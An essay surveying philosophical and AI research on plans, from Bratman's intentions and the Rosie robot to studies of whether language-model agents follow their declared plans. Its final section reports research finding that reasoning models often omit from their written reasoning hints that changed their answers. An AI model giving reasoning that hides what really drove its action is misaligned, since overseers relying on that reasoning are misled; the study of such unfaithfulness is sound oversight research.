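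The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a similar account of plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which are incomplete when people adopt them and guide their later reasoning. He then worked with two researchers at SRI to turn the account into a design for a machine. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988) gives the example of someone who intends to buy a book on her way back from a lecture but has not decided which route to take or which credit card to use. Her plans for the day also leave a gap between a meeting and the time she has to pick up her child.

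Her plan to buy the book guides her even though it is incomplete. She has to fill it in early enough to carry it out, so it gives her a definite problem, which is how to get to the bookstore. The plan also rules out options. She should be able to carry out all her plans together if her beliefs are true, so she need not consider anything that would make her miss the store. How much she can exclude depends on how far she has filled in the plan. Spending all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan simply to buy it, because she could use a card. Finally, she can take her existing plans for granted when she makes new ones.

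Plans save an agent effort only if it doesn't keep reconsidering them, so they have to be fairly stable. Agre and Chapman had objected to planners because of the computation they require, but Bratman and colleagues use the demands of computation as a reason for having plans. The world changes while an agent thinks, so one that weighed every option at every moment might still be thinking when its information went out of date.

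If Bratman's account is right, a plan need not fix every action. Pointing out that plans leave gaps is still a fair objection to the plan-as-program view, whose supporters expected the plan to determine each step. But it does not count against Bratman, who expects plans to leave many actions open.

### A repair robot decides whether to change its plan

The 1988 design stores the agent's beliefs, desires and adopted plans, along with a library of methods it knows but may not decide to use. Bratman and colleagues illustrate it with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie's first job is a terminal with a faulty display. Rosie believes that picture tubes often burn out, assumes that this one has, and arrives with a replacement, but then discovers that somebody has turned off the contrast. The table shows how the design's five components handle this.

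| Component | What it does | What the plan contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoner | Proposes ways to fix the display, including a new tube | It sets the problem, and Rosie's beliefs supply the possible solutions |
| Opportunity analyzer | Proposes turning up the contrast | Nothing, because the proposal comes from what Rosie has just perceived |
| Compatibility filter | Finds that this conflicts with replacing the tube | It decides against the proposal, unless the override responds |
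| Filter override | Lets the proposal through because it is so much cheaper | Nothing, because the designer's settings determine when to reopen a decision |
| Deliberation | Compares the two repairs and chooses to turn up the contrast | It supplies one of the two options, and Rosie's beliefs and desires decide between them |

The plan alone decides the matter only when the filter blocks a proposal and the override is not triggered. A system that carried out plans mechanically would have replaced the tube, since the contrast setting did not prevent any step of that repair.

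Rosie's discovery about the contrast is one of six cases Bratman and colleagues describe. They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it does not, and either can be a mistake.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | It switches to a much cheaper repair, which is worth the time spent thinking |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | It switches to a slightly better repair, but the thinking costs more than it gains |
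| The old tube is repairable but will probably fail again soon | Yes | It keeps its plan and has wasted the time |
| A spare tube that is worse than its own | No | It loses nothing |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, and there is time to think | No | It misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, but important work is waiting | No | It saves time that is worth more than the improvement |

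In the last two cases, Rosie installs a tube it would have rejected if it had compared the two tubes. Its beliefs and desires favor the other tube, so only its earlier decision explains what it does. An incomplete plan can therefore change an agent's behavior. Rosie is imaginary, so this shows that such an agent is possible in principle, but it is not evidence that people work the same way.

No designer can avoid both kinds of mistake. If Rosie could tell in advance exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, it could make the change without deliberating. With a more sensitive override, Rosie finds more cheap repairs but wastes more time deliberating.

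The design also leaves the critics' hardest problems unsolved. To propose turning up the contrast, the opportunity analyzer has to pick out one knob from everything in the office, which is the same problem as the pen on the desk. Bratman and colleagues list this among the procedures that still had to be invented. Their design covers only Rosie's reasoning about what to do, so it does not explain how the robot finds the right terminal or loosens a screw.

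### How firmly to hold a plan

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, reviews later attempts to specify when an agent should reconsider. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested the 1988 design in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Their override looked only at points. It reopened the decision if a new hole was worth more than the current one by a margin that the experimenters could vary. Deliberation could then use a fuller estimate of what each hole was worth:

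points ÷ (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles it needs).

Suppose the margin is 10 points and the agent is heading for a 60-point hole. The hole is 5 squares away, and the single tile it needs is 5 squares from the hole, so the estimate is 60 ÷ (5 + 10) = 4. An 80-point hole then appears 10 squares away, and its tile is 15 squares from it. The 20-point difference triggers the override, but the estimate for the new hole is 80 ÷ (10 + 30) = 2, so the agent keeps its plan and has deliberated unnecessarily. The override is quick because it ignores distance, but this also means it sometimes triggers deliberation that doesn't change the plan.

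David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simulated world to compare rules for when an agent should reconsider its plan. Some agents reconsidered at every time step, some at longer intervals, and some only after finishing the current task. When the world changed slowly, the agents that waited until they had finished did better, because they wasted no time deliberating partway through. When it changed very fast, the agents that reconsidered constantly did best. How firmly an agent should hold its plan therefore depends on how fast its surroundings change, at least in a simulation where thinking takes time.

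Cariani objects that points exist only in Tileworld, and that judging the overall desirability of each option would take about as much effort as deliberating. He proposes that an agent reconsider when an incompatible option is good enough in a single respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. For Rosie, this might be the price of the parts. Rosie would then consider turning the contrast knob, which costs nothing, but ignore a spare tube at the same price as the one Rosie brought.

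### Partial plans in a working robot

Another group at SRI had built a system that acted on partial plans before Bratman, Israel and Pollack published their design. Georgeff and Lansky's *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987) describes a robot with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The robot ran on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which the philosopher John Pollock's *Planning Agents* calls the first working system of this type.

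PRS has a library of procedures, each suited to a certain goal and certain conditions. Many steps in a procedure are themselves goals, and the system chooses a procedure for such a step only when it reaches that step. It also keeps checking for new information while it acts. Georgeff and Lansky tested it on a robot called Flakey, which had to navigate and perform emergency tasks in a space station scenario. If a warning light comes on while such a robot is running an errand, the system can suspend the errand, start an emergency procedure and then resume the errand.

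PRS avoids much of Agre and Chapman's complaint about excessive detail because it postpones decisions until the robot has better information. But engineers wrote its procedures, so it can handle only the kinds of emergency they foresaw.

Pollack argued in "The Uses of Plans" (1992) that AI researchers had paid too little attention to what plans are for besides guiding action. Agents also use them to control their own reasoning and to coordinate with one another. In what she called overloading, an agent achieves a second goal with an action it already intends to take. If Rosie is going to the storeroom for a tube, it can also get a cable there for the next job. There may be a better cable elsewhere, but Rosie avoids having to search for one. Overloading uses the plan to find a suitable action, whereas the filter uses it only to exclude actions.

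*There's More to Life Than Making Plans* (Pollack and Horty, 1999) lists what an agent has to do besides making a plan: watch its surroundings, assess alternatives, fill in details, decide how committed to remain, and coordinate with other agents. Much of this is work that Agre and Chapman had said a mechanical executive could not do, so by 1999 some planning researchers had accepted a good part of the criticism.

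### Worlds built to suit a plan

The claim that no limited agent can make a plan for every situation has to mean that no such agent can specify a sensible action for every situation in advance. Taken literally, the claim is false, because a plan can end with the line "if anything else happens, stop". That line covers every remaining situation, but stopping is not always sensible, for example when a robot is halfway across a road.

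A trained chess network that plays without search can select a move, usually a good one, in any position. Calling the network a plan would make it trivially true that a plan controls the play, because the network is the player's entire method of deciding.

The claim also applies only to open worlds. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, accepts that a robot may follow a program without checking its effects if the task is simple and the setting carefully engineered. The plan-as-program view is correct for an industrial arm that works behind a fence, where clamps hold each part in the same place, because the arm's next movement depends only on the current line of its program.

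Engineers have to build and maintain such settings. Someone loads the clamps, clears jams and replaces worn parts, and the arm's program covers none of this work. So a planner can give a plan more control by adding branches for more situations, or an engineer can do so by preventing those situations from arising. Factories show that prevention can succeed where adding branches would be hopeless, but nobody can control a kitchen or a city street in the same way.

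### Where interpretation stops

The smaller plans that a defender of planning might use to fill the gaps in a plan would have gaps of their own. A cook who reads "season to taste" could follow a further rule, such as adding salt until the soup tastes as it did last time. But the cook would still have to judge whether it tastes the same, and would have to apply any rule for judging that as well.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this kind of regress to argue against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. People can choose and apply a rule well or badly. If choosing and applying it well required consulting another rule, nobody could ever begin. Ryle accepted that people often think before they act, but denied that this is what makes an action intelligent.

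Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000 but then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and insists he is going on in the same way. All the teacher's examples fit the pupil's version of the rule, and he could misunderstand any further explanation too. If people had to interpret a rule before they could follow it, no rule would determine what to do.

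Wittgenstein thought there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, so he did not conclude that rules are useless. In his view, people show this grasp by what they do after training in a common practice. A signpost is good enough if people normally go the right way when they see it, even though someone could read it backward.

An agent cannot understand a plan only by following other plans. At some point it just acts, through skill, habit or the way it is built. This supports the premise that something other than the plan has to fill the gaps. But the same is true of computers, and programs do control them. A processor's circuits add two numbers without looking up instructions for how to add.

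The difference is in what the basic abilities contribute. A processor gives the same result whenever it performs the same instruction on the same data, but Agre and Chapman's arcade players used their own judgment about when and how to obey "Turn left!" When an agent uses its skills to make choices like these, the plan only partly controls what it does. The regress therefore shows that a plan cannot completely control such an agent, but it doesn't show that the plan has no control.

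Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's version of the regress in "Knowing How" (2001), arguing that using knowledge doesn't always involve a separate act of consulting it. The Sokoban network fits their argument, because it uses its routes without a separate part that looks them up. But the argument doesn't save the plan-as-program view from the regress, because in that view the executive has to read the plan line by line.

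### Appointments, partners and long projects

The critics also have something to explain. Suppose someone is reading in a library at two o'clock and has a dentist's appointment across town at three. Nothing in the library relates to the dentist. If people decide what to do afresh at each moment, it is not obvious why this reader would leave.

Agre's answer was what he called a running argument, in which an agent continually updates its reasoning about what to do at the moment. His program recorded the reasons for each conclusion, so when something changed it had to rethink only the conclusions that depended on the change. Someone who can't find a spoon while making dinner still has the same ingredients and nearly all the same reasons for cooking them. A running argument can refer to plans as well as to what the agent sees. The reader can therefore include the appointment among the premises,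 and at half past two it becomes a reason to leave. Agre and Chapman add that a plan often works as a reminder.

Bratman's argument that plans save deliberation is weaker for an agent that can easily update its reasons, because such an agent gains little by refusing to reconsider. But easy updating does not make its decisions stable. Suppose a reader has an appointment, and at every minute one more page seems worth slightly more than leaving a minute earlier. If they decide afresh each minute, they could still be reading at three, even though at two they would have rejected that outcome. Agre could reply that the appointment is a strong enough reason to outweigh another page. But if it has this weight partly because the reader has already decided to go, it is very close to what Bratman means by an intention.

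The remaining disagreement is over how a plan influences a decision. Agre and Chapman describe a plan as something to draw on "on an equal basis with other resources". For Bratman, a plan has a different status from other resources because it affects which options the agent considers at all. Psychologists could test this by checking whether people who have settled on a plan pass over alternatives they would otherwise choose, as Rosie does with the spare tube.

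Agre also thought that people need to plan ahead less than they suppose. Planning can prevent trouble, but someone who plans in advance has less information than someone on the spot, and most trouble is minor. For example, he once tried to light a dark hallway, hit the switch for his own room by mistake, and was in complete darkness until he flipped it back. People remember the rare breakfast they spilled and forget the many that went well. Agre admitted that his mistake was unusually easy to reverse, unlike a missed flight. He left it to later research to determine which kinds of trouble do not resolve themselves, and called the use of plans "an advanced topic".

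People who are together can coordinate a great deal without planning. In an ordinary conversation, nobody schedules the turns. A speaker may choose who talks next by asking them a question. Otherwise, someone else can start, and if nobody does, the speaker can go on. *Plans and Situated Actions* attributes the success of such interaction to the participants' access to the same situation, which Agre and Chapman's arcade players also had.

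This explanation does not work for two people who agree on Monday to have lunch on Friday. They share no situation in the meantime, and each relies on the other not to drop the plan whenever something slightly better comes up. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, model groups whose members are committed to a joint activity but have only partial knowledge of how they will carry it out. If one cook agrees to make the soup and another the main course, neither needs to know the other's recipe, but the first should not take the only large pot if the second needs it.

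In a project that lasts months, the critics can explain much of the continuity in people's work by the state of the materials and by routine. Builders can see fairly easily that a house without a roof needs one, and they turn up on Monday because they do so every Monday. But this doesn't explain why the builder ordered the windows eight weeks before there were any walls to put them in. Somebody had to work backward from the date when the crew would need them. Agre does not deny this, since he writes that people regularly make and use plans against a background of improvisation. The builder has to improvise as well as plan, because the schedule doesn't specify what to do when it rains and the crane is late.

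### Determining, constraining and describing

The argument against control has different consequences for three claims about plans.

In one sense of plan-governed agency, plans determine action, meaning that the plan and the monitoring conditions it specifies fix everything the agent does. This is the plan-as-program view. The argument refutes it for open worlds, though it can be true of an industrial robot arm behind a fence. Rao and Georgeff (1995) write that an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions "determine the system's behaviour", but they mean all three together. An agent's whole internal state can determine its response to a situation even though its plan does not.

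Another claim is that plans constrain action by excluding some options and giving the agent particular problems to solve. Neither gaps in a plan nor the need to interpret it counts against this claim. Rosie shows that the claim is coherent, the Tileworld experiments show that holding to a plan can be useful, and the Sokoban experiments show that a trained network can work in this way. The claim would be false for human beings if people who had made a plan still considered every option as freely as people who had not.

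The last claim, that plans only describe action and have no effect on it, is too strong. Some of what Suchman wrote invites this reading, especially her point that people use plans in hindsight to account for what they did. But her canoeist's plan affects where the canoe enters the rapids. Anscombe's example of a shopper with a list and a detective who records what he buys also counts against the claim. If the cart contains margarine and the detective has written "butter", his list is wrong. If the shopper's own list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in what he bought. Still, the two lists can be identical, so a match between a plan and what someone did does not show that they used the plan.

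Plan-governed agency is therefore a coherent model if "governed" means constrained. But calling an agent plan-governed in this sense tells us little unless we specify which options its plans exclude and what would make it reconsider. If every proposal triggered Rosie's override, Rosie would still have plans, but they would not exclude anything.

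## What knowing an agent's plan lets an observer predict

If an agent's plans limit what it does, someone who reads them should be able to predict some of its behavior. This is one reason to want AI systems to act on explicit plans. People could read a plan before the system acted, reject it if it was dangerous, and know roughly what to expect if they approved it.

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) argues for organizing AI systems as an "open agency", in which some models propose a variety of plans and others criticize and compare them to help select one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan a little at a time, while independent systems monitor the results and guide revisions. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that both makes and carries out its plans, which may be "uninterpretable and in effect secret". He has large projects in mind, such as building a factory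 or developing a drug.

Drexler expects the plans to be readable because one system writes them and another has to act on them, so they can't stay hidden inside a network. He adds that people may also be able to read them, "with caveats", and that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection".

However, an agent may be able to act on a plan that is too unclear for someone else to review. The walkers who followed Agre's directions to the subway could see the fence and the hill, but someone reading the directions at a desk could not have known that "left up the hill" begins with a detour to the right. A reviewer who approves a plan in advance has the same problem. A plan may also be too long to review. In the discussion below Drexler's essay, one reader pointed out that a plan for medical nanomachines could contain far more instructions than people could check, so other AI systems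 would have to check it.

Drexler's design includes small steps, monitoring and revision, so it does not rely only on reading plans. The claim that readers can predict what will happen from a plan is stronger, and whether it holds depends on what they want to know.

### Four things to foresee

Drexler mentions travel planning as an everyday use of his model. Suppose an AI agent's plan for a trip to Lisbon is to find a flight that arrives before noon on Monday, book a hotel near the conference, and spend at most $1,500.

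| What a reader might want to foresee | In the Lisbon example | What the reader has to know besides the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sequence of actions | Which websites the agent searches, in what order, and which flight it books | What the agent will find at each step, and how it fills gaps in the plan |
| The outcome | The traveler has a suitable flight and a room | Whether the agent can recover when something goes wrong |
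| What the agent will not do | It will not spend more than $1,500 | How the agent interprets the limit, and how reliably it keeps to it |
| When the agent will depart from the plan | What it does if every morning flight is full | What it monitors, and what it treats as a good enough reason to change course |

An observer who knows an agent's plan can sometimes predict that the agent will stay within a spending limit much more reliably than they can predict its exact steps. Suppose a plan has 50 independent steps, and the agent carries out each one as the observer expects with probability 0.95. The chance that the whole plan unfolds as expected is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If the agent keeps to the spending limit at each step with probability 0.999, the chance that it does so throughout is 0.999^50, or about 95 percent.

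The outcome can be just as predictable as the limit if the agent corrects its mistakes. Suppose it corrects 98 percent of its departures from the sequence the reader expected, and any uncorrected departure ruins the trip. Each step then has a 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, probability of ruining the trip, so the agent succeeds about 95 percent of the time, although it follows the expected sequence only 8 percent of the time. Similarly, in Brooks's example of force control, nobody can tell exactly how the peg will slide, but the designer has found a process that gets it into the hole from a wide range of starting positions.

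The calculation makes a limit easier to predict than an exact sequence only because it assumes a higher probability at each step. This is often reasonable, since many different bookings cost less than $1,500 and only one sequence is exactly the expected one. But an agent that kept to a limit with probability 0.95 per step would break it in 92 percent of 50-step plans. Even at 0.999 per step, the chance that the agent never breaks the limit over 100 such plans is less than 1 percent.

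The assumption that the steps are independent also matters. An agent that has misread a limit may break it repeatedly, so its mistakes may be concentrated in a few plans. If its mistakes always occurred together, the agent would break the limit at every step of one plan in a thousand and at no step of the other 999. A reader would need to know how an agent's mistakes are distributed, as well as how many it makes.

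A reader can also predict behavior from a limit in ordinary language only if the agent understands it the same way. One of Agre and Chapman's Gauntlet players warned against going below a certain line, but all the players eventually did, because they understood that it was time to attack the monsters that made it dangerous. Someone who had only read the warning would have expected them to stay above the line. A payment card with a $1,500 limit removes this uncertainty, but the reader is then relying on the card rather than the plan.

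Departures from a plan are often the hardest behavior to predict, because the plan usually doesn't specify when its user will abandon it. A purely mechanical executive is easier to predict because it stops when a condition listed in the plan fails. Rosie, the imaginary repair robot, might change its plan because of a contrast knob that isn't in the plan. To predict this, an observer would need to know what Rosie can perceive and how large a saving makes it reconsider.

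### Knowing every branch

Someone who knows a machine's plan may still be unable to predict everything it will do, even if the plan completely controls it. Suppose that a machine executes its plan exactly as written, and that the plan contains b tests, each of which sends the machine down one of two branches. There are up to 2^b paths through the plan, which is more than a billion for 30 tests. The plan specifies what the machine does after each test, but the results depend on the machine's surroundings. A reader with a 90 percent chance of guessing each result correctly, independently of the others, would predict a path through all 30 tests only about 4 percent of the time.

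The reader of such a program can still check all its paths at once, without working out which one it will take. If a booking program makes only one payment, and the line that makes the payment rejects any amount above $1,500, the program cannot spend more than that on any of the billion paths. The check depends on the machine doing only what is in the program, so it gives less assurance about an executive that fills gaps in the plan with its own steps.

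### Proofs about machines without plans

An observer can also have this kind of assurance about a machine that has no plan. *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defined what a machine knows by how its internal state corresponds to its surroundings. In this approach, called situated automata, a part of a machine carries the information that a door is open if that part has its present value only when the door is open. The machine does not need to store a sentence about the door.

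Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, show how to build machines whose states are sure to be correct in this sense. Let M(v) be the condition that a value v stands for, and let S(p) be everything that must be true one tick of the clock later if p is true now. Let R(p) be the most specific value that the machine can store when p is true. If the machine has stored v and receives an input u, its next value should be

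R(S(M(u) and M(v))).

One of their examples is a register that holds a lower bound on the age of a man called Fred. The value 14 means he is at least 14, and a separate bit shows whether the stored value counts as a bound. Suppose the bit is off at the start, so there is no bound to be wrong. At each tick, the circuit compares the stored bound with any new one it receives and keeps the larger. If both are correct, so is the larger, and it will still be correct at the next tick because Fred does not get younger. By induction, the register is never wrong as long as its inputs are accurate.

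This proof is about information, but another of their tools, Gapps, deals with action. A designer gives Gapps a goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and Gapps compiles them into a circuit that links conditions to actions. The circuit doesn't consult the goal or the rules while it runs. Rosenschein and Kaelbling report proving that whenever the circuit prescribes an action, the action leads to the goal. Their proof about Gapps doesn't guarantee that the circuit has an action for every situation, so a designer has to check that separately.

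The meaning of "leads to" depends on the kind of goal. If the goal is to keep something true that is true now, the action must ensure that it is still true at the next instant. If the goal is to bring something about, the action only has to leave it possible for that to happen eventually, a condition they admit may seem too weak. An observer can therefore use the proof to predict what the machine will prevent more firmly than what it will achieve.

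The proof can also leave the exact sequence of actions open. In one example, a robot has two ticks to get block A onto B and B onto C. If B is already on C, and A and B are clear, the program allows the robot to put A on B immediately or to put A on the table first, which still leaves time to finish the tower.

In another example, a robot that can talk and push blocks has three goals, in order of priority: not crashing, getting a block into a certain room, and not bothering people. It normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, where the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, the robot's circuit drops the lowest-priority goal, and the robot asks a person to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing it. An observer who knows the order of priorities can predict both the request for help and the return to pushing, though the robot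 has no plan that specifies these steps.

All these guarantees depend on the designer's description of the world. If a sensor is wrong or the rules omit something relevant, the proof no longer applies. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) found in *What Can Machines Know?* that the properties of knowledge defined this way depend subtly on assumptions about the system, such as whether it is deterministic.

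Knowing how a machine is built is not enough to predict its behavior without such an analysis. Agre and Chapman designed Pengi by imagining common patterns of play and wiring a circuit to produce them. They knew its design in detail, yet report that it combined its activities "in useful ways we didn't anticipate". Neither Pengi nor the block-pushing robot has a plan that anyone could read while it acts. The robot is easier to predict because its designers worked out statements that hold in every situation covered by their rules.

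### The observer's own plan

An observer can also predict a machine's behavior by attributing a plan to it. Brooks wrote that plans are "a useful level of abstraction for a designer or observer" but are of no use to a robot in operation. Someone who has watched his robot Herbert collect soda cans could write down the steps and use that list to predict what it will do next, although Herbert has no such list.

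The list predicts Herbert's behavior only as long as nobody interferes. If a person puts a can between Herbert's fingers while it is searching, an observer relying on the list would expect it to keep searching, but Herbert grasps the can at once. An observer who knows which sensor readings trigger each action would predict Herbert's behavior correctly with or without the interference. A record of what a machine usually does is therefore less useful for prediction than a description of what makes it act.

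The first half of Brooks's remark is sound, but the second half is too general. Rosie's plan has an operational effect when it keeps the robot from comparing two spare tubes. If an agent uses its plan this way, an observer who knows the plan can predict which options the agent will probably ignore. A summary of the agent's past behavior could not show this if the agent had never met those options before.

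### Legible and predictable motion

Research on robots that work beside people distinguishes what a robot is trying to do from how it will do it. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found that a movement can make one easier for an observer to work out and the other harder. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this difference to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for others, but their friends would expect a private diary to be in their usual scrawl.

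In one model, the observer expects the robot to keep some quantity C low, such as the length of its hand's path. The observer treats a path's probability as proportional to e^(−C), so paths with higher C are less probable. To guess the goal, the observer compares how well the motion so far fits each possible goal.

A simplified example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose one cup is 4 units straight ahead of a robot's hand, and another is 4 units ahead and 3 to the right. The robot wants the cup on the right. It can reach directly for it, or move 3 units right and then 4 forward. For each cup, the detour is the distance the hand has already moved, plus the shortest remaining distance to that cup, minus the direct distance to it from the start. If both cups seemed equally likely at first, the observer's confidence that the robot wants a given cup is proportional to e^(−detour).

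| | Straight reach | Reach that goes right first |
|---|---|---|
| Detour for the right cup after 3 units | 0 | 2 |
| Detour for the other cup after 3 units | 1.4 | 4 |
| Observer's probability that the goal is the right cup | 80 percent | 88 percent |
| Length of the whole path | 5 | 7 |

Going right first makes the goal clearer, but an observer who already knew the goal would find this path about seven times less likely than the straight one. So a robot may have to move in a less expected way to show what it is doing.

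Experiments with people who had no experience of the robots supported this distinction. Dragan and Srinivasa used a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human as the actors. They found that some unpredictability often helped to convey the goal, but too much confused observers. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), they therefore limited how far the robot could stray from the expected path. Exaggerated movements within this limit made the goal significantly clearer, but people became less confident that they knew what the robot intended when it went beyond the limit. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested such movements in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that legible and predictable motion improved performance and increased people's trust and comfort.

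These studies mostly cover short movements, where it is reasonable to assume that people expect an efficient path. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, extend the distinction to plans in general and warn that people's expectations about longer tasks vary much more. They also separate a plan an observer finds reasonable from one the observer can predict. If two routes to a goal are equally short, either would seem reasonable, but the observer can't tell which one the robot will take until it makes a move that rules out the other.

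An observer's predictions can improve while an agent is acting. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines predictability for an observer who has seen the start of a behavior and must predict the rest. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a method in which a robot chooses its first few moves to make the remaining ones easy to predict, even if the first moves look odd. Someone supervising an agent could similarly check its progress at points where few continuations remain, instead of trying to predict everything from the plan.

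Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an observer can predict an agent's actions correctly and still be wrong about its goal. If you think a driver is going to the airport, but she is going to a gas station just before it, you can predict every turn correctly until the last one. A reviewer who approves a plan can make the same mistake if the plan covers only the steps that the actual and assumed goals share.

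## Whether language-model agents do what their plans say

Someone who approves a language-model agent's plan also has to know whether the agent will follow it. In a common design called ReAct, nothing enforces the plan. The model reads the task and the record so far, chooses an action such as opening a file or clicking a link, receives the result, and chooses again. The plan is just text near the start of that record. The model can interpret the plan, as Agre and Chapman thought a capable executive should, but it can also ignore it.

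Researchers can compare an agent's plan with the steps it then takes, or they can change the plan and measure the effect on its behavior. Changing the plan gives better evidence of influence, because a plan can match a record of the agent's steps for other reasons, as the shopper's list matched the detective's.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared the plans and actions of three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in simulated rooms), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (real bugs in software projects). Each model wrote a plan, then worked on the task in a ReAct loop with the plan in view. A rule-based checker counted the plan as kept if the agent did every step in the stated order,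 however many other actions it took in between.

| Benchmark | Runs that kept the plan (range across the three models) | DeepSeek's success without a plan | DeepSeek's success with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 44% | 48% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 6% | 4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 38% | 36% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 46% | 47% |

The models kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven. Some decline is unavoidable because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. DeepSeek's drop from 37 to 21 percent is about what one would expect if each step had the same chance of being kept. Gemma's drop from 50 to 5 percent is much steeper, perhaps because harder tasks get longer plans.

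These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 ALFWorld runs, the checker agreed only modestly with two human raters, and the raters agreed about as poorly with each other (their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). So even people who have the plan and the full record often disagree about whether the agent followed the plan. The same difficulty arises with Agre and Chapman's arcade players, since turning right could count as obeying "Turn left!"

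The test is also strict, because an agent that sensibly drops an unnecessary step fails it. A low score therefore doesn't show that the agents ignored their plans. But anyone who expected them to follow the exact sequence of steps would have been wrong in most runs on three of the four benchmarks.

The quality of the plans also did little to predict success. A language model rated each plan from 0 to 3, using a rubric in the style of *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025). On ALFWorld, the correlation between a plan's rating and success at the task was never stronger than 0.18. Most of the average ratings were above 2.4, which left little variation to correlate with success. Still, approving only the plans that looked good would hardly have raised the success rate.

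### Changing the plan

The largest experiment on altered plans uses SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs. Its standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran four models under eight versions of these instructions. The 21,120 runs covered 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified and a smaller set from a harder benchmark.

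They scored each run on three fractions. One is the share of the plan's phases that occurred. Another is the share that first occurred in the right order. The last is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number in the plan or the run, which penalizes extra kinds of activity. The compliance score is the cube root of their product. If an agent only finds the code and patches it, its score is

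(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

An agent can therefore skip half the plan and still get a score that looks respectable.

When the researchers deleted the plan, all four models solved fewer problems. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved only slightly fewer, because they went through most of the phases anyway. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it, and DeepSeek-R1's success fell substantially, even though it had followed the plan less closely than the other models. How closely an agent's behavior matches a plan is therefore a poor measure of how much the plan influences it. Devstral-small matched the plan closely mostly because it worked that way without one, while DeepSeek-R1 benefited from the plan even though it often departed from it.

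Leaving one phase out of the plan could do more harm than removing the whole plan. Without any plan, Devstral and GPT-5 mini often wrote a test to reproduce the bug. When the plan listed every phase except reproduction, they did so less consistently and solved notably fewer problems. This resembles Bratman's claim that a plan affects which options an agent considers, though here the plan made the agents less likely to take a useful step.

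Another version of the plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug. An agent that followed the old order would score 0.75 for order under this plan, because three of the four phases would still be in sequence. Devstral averaged 0.75 on the problems it solved and 0.71 on the rest, which suggests that it largely kept to the old order. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching, but it had also done that without a plan.

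Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all four models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan otherwise becomes less prominent as file contents and error messages accumulate. These agents seem to have partly lost track of their plans, rather than keeping them until they had a reason to reconsider, as the agents Bratman describes do.

The evidence on this question is still thin. The models may have been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems, and DeepSeek-R1 issued malformed commands in hundreds of runs, so the plan does not account for all its failures. The analysis covers only 31 problems from the harder benchmark, where compliance was 13 percent lower on average. Both studies used small or older models, so their results may not apply to the strongest agents of late 2026. Neither study altered a plan that an agent had written for itself, or gave an agent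 a plan for a goal other than the one in its task. Within those limits, the results suggest that an observer needs to know a model's habits as well as its plan to predict what it will do.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each answer or action. This reasoning might predict the action better than a plan does, because it is written closer to the time of the action. But a model can write a plausible argument for an answer even when something else determined that answer.

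Chen and colleagues tested this in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

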